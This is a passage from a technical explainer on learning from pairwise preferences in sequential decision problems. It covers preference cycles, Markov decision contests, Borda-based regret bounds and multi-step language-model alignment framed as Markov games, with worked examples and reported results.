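The fit can also pick the wrong action when there is no cycle. In an example from Xing, A is better than B, and B is better than C. Annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time. The majority prefers the better action in every pair, but the fit ranks B first because B's average win rate is 64% and A's is 60%. Such labels could arise if C's faults are obvious next to B but A's advantages take careful study to notice.

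### Where cycles come from

Annotators with perfectly consistent rankings can produce a cycle when a designer pools their labels:

| Annotator | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | c |
| 2 | b | c | a |
| 3 | c | a | b |

Two of the three annotators prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. A single annotator who uses several criteria can produce the same cycle. In *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) give the example of an annotator who judges a robot by its position, speed and stability, and prefers whichever option is better on two of the three. This rule gives the cycle above if the rows of the table are criteria instead of annotators.

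Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the criterion they applied. For action values, hidden context also includes the continuation policy the annotator expects. Pooled labels can therefore form a cycle even if each person's labels follow a valid action-value function.

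Comparing single rollouts can also produce a cycle. Suppose a returns 2, 4 or 9, b returns 1, 6 or 8, and c returns 3, 5 or 7, with equal probability. If the higher return always wins, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each with probability 5/9. All three have an expected return of 5, so equal scores are correct, and averaging many rollouts turns the cycle into a tie.

Evidence from language models suggests that cycles exist but are not very common. Xing analysed 15,001 votes on 32 models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. No set of scores could reproduce 4.2% of the total squared size of the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). Pooling votes from many people and prompts could explain the excess. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) deliberately used a preference model that violates Bradley–Terry,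 yet only 1.4% of 1,000 triples of summaries formed a cycle. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo's judgements were generally less consistent when the systems were closer in quality. These studies compared models or complete responses, so cycles may be more or less common in step-level labels.

### Markov decision contests

Weng (2017), in *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making*, describes three responses to cycles: assume conditions that rule them out, rank the options with a voting rule such as the Borda count, or look for the best random mixture. In the three-action cycle, an agent that picks each action a third of the time wins half its comparisons with any fixed action. Against a, for example, its probability of winning is

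⅓ × 50% + ⅓ × 27% + ⅓ × 73% = 50%

Any fixed choice loses to one of the others 73% of the time.

Colaço Carr and colleagues extend this idea to long tasks with a model called the Markov decision contest. A preference margin M(x, y) measures how strongly the user prefers state-action pair x to state-action pair y, and M(y, x) = −M(x, y). For example, M(x, y) could be the probability that the user prefers x to y, minus one half. The average margin of one policy against another is the average of M(x, y) when x is drawn from the first policy's long-run behaviour and y from the second's. A policy is optimal if its average margin against every other policy is at least zero. If M(x, y) = r(x) − r(y) for a reward function r, the optimal policies are those with the highest average reward, so ordinary reinforcement learning is a special case.

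The proofs assume a finite task in which the long-run behaviour of any fixed policy doesn't depend on where it starts. Under this assumption, some policy that depends only on the current state is optimal, even compared with policies that use their whole history, though it may have to choose actions at random. A linear program finds such a policy in time polynomial in the number of states and actions. With 10 states and 3 actions, the program has 41 variables, while there are 59,049 deterministic policies.

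For larger tasks, Colaço Carr and colleagues propose Hedged Policy Iteration:

1. Estimate how often the current policy visits each state-action pair.
2. Score each pair by its average margin against pairs drawn from the current policy.
3. Add up the expected scores over future steps to get a Q-function.
4. Make actions with higher values more likely, and repeat.

In the three-action cycle, c has the highest value when the policy mostly picks a, b does once the policy favours c, and a does once it favours b. The algorithm therefore returns a policy that matches the average behaviour over all rounds rather than the latest policy. If the task also has no periodic behaviour, the returned policy's disadvantage against its strongest rival is at most proportional to 1/√K after K rounds.

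They tested the algorithm on 13 simulated control tasks, two of which had cyclic preferences. In one of these, a walking robot should prefer height to speed, speed to stability, and stability to height, so the best policy spends a third of its time on each. On both cyclic tasks and six of the other eleven, the algorithm learned more efficiently than an earlier method based on whole-trajectory preferences. It learned less efficiently on one. In most tasks, averaging the preference signal over more steps made learning worse, which supports using finer feedback. The margins in the main experiments were calculated by formula, but the advantage remained when the algorithms learned them from 100,000 comparisons.

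Step-level comparisons provide only some of the comparisons required for a contest, because M also compares actions taken in different states. The labels should also reflect only the current step, or the algorithm will count later consequences twice.

### When the contest and Bradley–Terry disagree

Even if labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the optimal policy in a contest can differ from the one that maximises average reward. The earlier example of a risky and a safe action also applies to policies. If one policy earns 10 on a fifth of its steps and 0 on the rest, and another always earns 1, the first has the higher average reward but wins only 41.5% of comparisons between random steps when β is 1. The second policy therefore wins the contest if the margin is the preference probability minus one half.

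The two approaches agree if the margin is the log-odds of the preference, because the log-odds equal r(x) − r(y) under Bradley–Terry. When the labels come from a Bradley–Terry model, Colaço Carr and colleagues therefore suggest fitting M with σ(M) as the preference probability.

They can still disagree when the labels don't fit the Bradley–Terry model. In Xing's example, A beats both alternatives, so always choosing A is optimal in the contest with either margin, but the fitted Bradley–Terry model ranks B first.

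### Learning when preferences change

Tsuchiya and colleagues use the Borda count to learn from comparisons that may be inconsistent or change over time. In each state, the learner shows two of K options, as a recommender system might, and sees only which one wins. The pair it shows can affect the next state. Preferences can change arbitrarily between episodes, but not in response to what the learner does.

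An option's loss is its probability of losing to a randomly drawn option, and a pair's loss is the average of its two options' losses. These losses are numbers that add up over the H steps of an episode, so the task has a Q-function again. Regret is the learner's total loss over T episodes minus that of the best fixed policy chosen in hindsight, so the learner doesn't have to match a policy that adapts to every change.

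With S states and known transitions, the lowest achievable worst-case regret over many episodes is of order

(H³SK)^(1/3) T^(2/3)

apart from logarithmic factors. Average regret per episode shrinks as T^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many episodes. Learning is slow because the algorithm estimates Borda counts by sometimes showing random pairs, including poor ones. In the hardest tasks, informative comparisons also lead to worse states for the rest of the episode. If the pair did not affect the next state, H³ would become H², which reduces the bound by a factor of about 2.7 when H is 20. Not knowing the transitions adds only terms that grow more slowly with T.

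Borda counts depend on which options are available. In Xing's example, B ranks first only because it beats C so often. Removing C would put A first, even though nobody's preference between A and B would change. Low regret in this setting means doing well by the Borda ranking, which may not put first the option that a majority prefers to each of the others.

### Multi-step alignment as a game

Wu, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games*, apply the game approach to language models. Two policies, π and ρ, start from the same prompt and continue separately. At each turn, a judge estimates the probability r that the first conversation so far is better than the second. Each policy tries to maximise its total over all turns. If (s, a) is the first policy's state and action and (u, b) is the second's, the pairwise Q-function satisfies a Bellman equation:

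Q^{π,ρ}(s, a; u, b) = r(s, a; u, b) + E[V^{π,ρ}(next s; next u)]

Their first algorithm, MPO, makes a response more likely if it has a high average value against the current policy. The second, OMPO, also uses the previous round to anticipate how the opponent is changing. At an equilibrium, neither policy can gain by changing alone. To get within ε of one, MPO needs on the order of 1/ε² updates and OMPO on the order of 1/ε. In ten random grid worlds, OMPO came very close to equilibrium after 100 updates, while MPO took 2,000.

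Wu and colleagues also trained one 7-billion-parameter model for conversation and another for mathematics. GPT-4o mini graded the conversations from 1 to 10:

| Method | Conversation, best of three rounds | Mathematics, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.22 | 70.5% |
| DPO on whole conversations | 6.36 | not tested |
| SPPO (win rates of whole conversations) | 6.58 | not tested |
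| Step-DPO with the same judge | 6.55 | 71.8% |
| MPO | 6.74 | 72.6% |
| OMPO | 6.78 | 72.8% |

The original Step-DPO, which used GPT-4 to find the first mistake, also reached 72.6% in mathematics. The improvements are modest and do not show that cycles held back the other methods. In the conversation experiment, MPO and OMPO also estimated Q from the judge's comparison of two responses to the same conversation, ignoring later turns. Including later turns helped slightly in the first two rounds and made little difference by the third. The results therefore support comparing responses turn by turn more than using long-run pairwise values.

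### What the designer gives up

For 1,000 state-action pairs, an ordinary Q-function contains 1,000 numbers, while a preference margin contains 499,500. The Q-function in a contest also contains only 1,000 numbers, but they change whenever the opponent changes.

Margins can still be summed and discounted, and Colaço Carr and colleagues prove a version of the performance difference lemma for contests. However, the result only compares a policy with a particular rival. If one policy's return is 0.1 higher than a second's, and the second's is 0.1 higher than a third's, the first beats the third by 0.2. With general margins, the third policy may beat the first even if the first beats the second and the second beats the third. A designer therefore has to evaluate each new policy against every rival of interest, and has no single return to weigh against its cost.

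This loss is hard to justify unless the cycles are substantial, and a designer can check that directly. With 1,000 labels for each pair in a three-action loop and preference shares near 73%, the sum of the log-odds around the loop has a standard error of about 0.12. A sum of 3 would be clear evidence against a single set of scores, while a sum of 0.1 would be consistent with one.

If the cycle comes from pooling, the designer can instead record the annotator or criterion behind each label and fit a separate Q-function for each. Weng notes that when several objectives are combined in a weighted sum, the solution is the same whether the weights are applied to rewards, trajectories or values. For a fixed continuation policy, a weighted sum of the separate Q-functions is therefore an ordinary Q-function for the weighted rewards. The designer has to choose the weights and put the separate fits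 on a common scale, since the labels determine neither. A weighted sum of separate Q* functions does not work in general, because each Q* gives the value of an action when the agent later acts optimally for a different objective.
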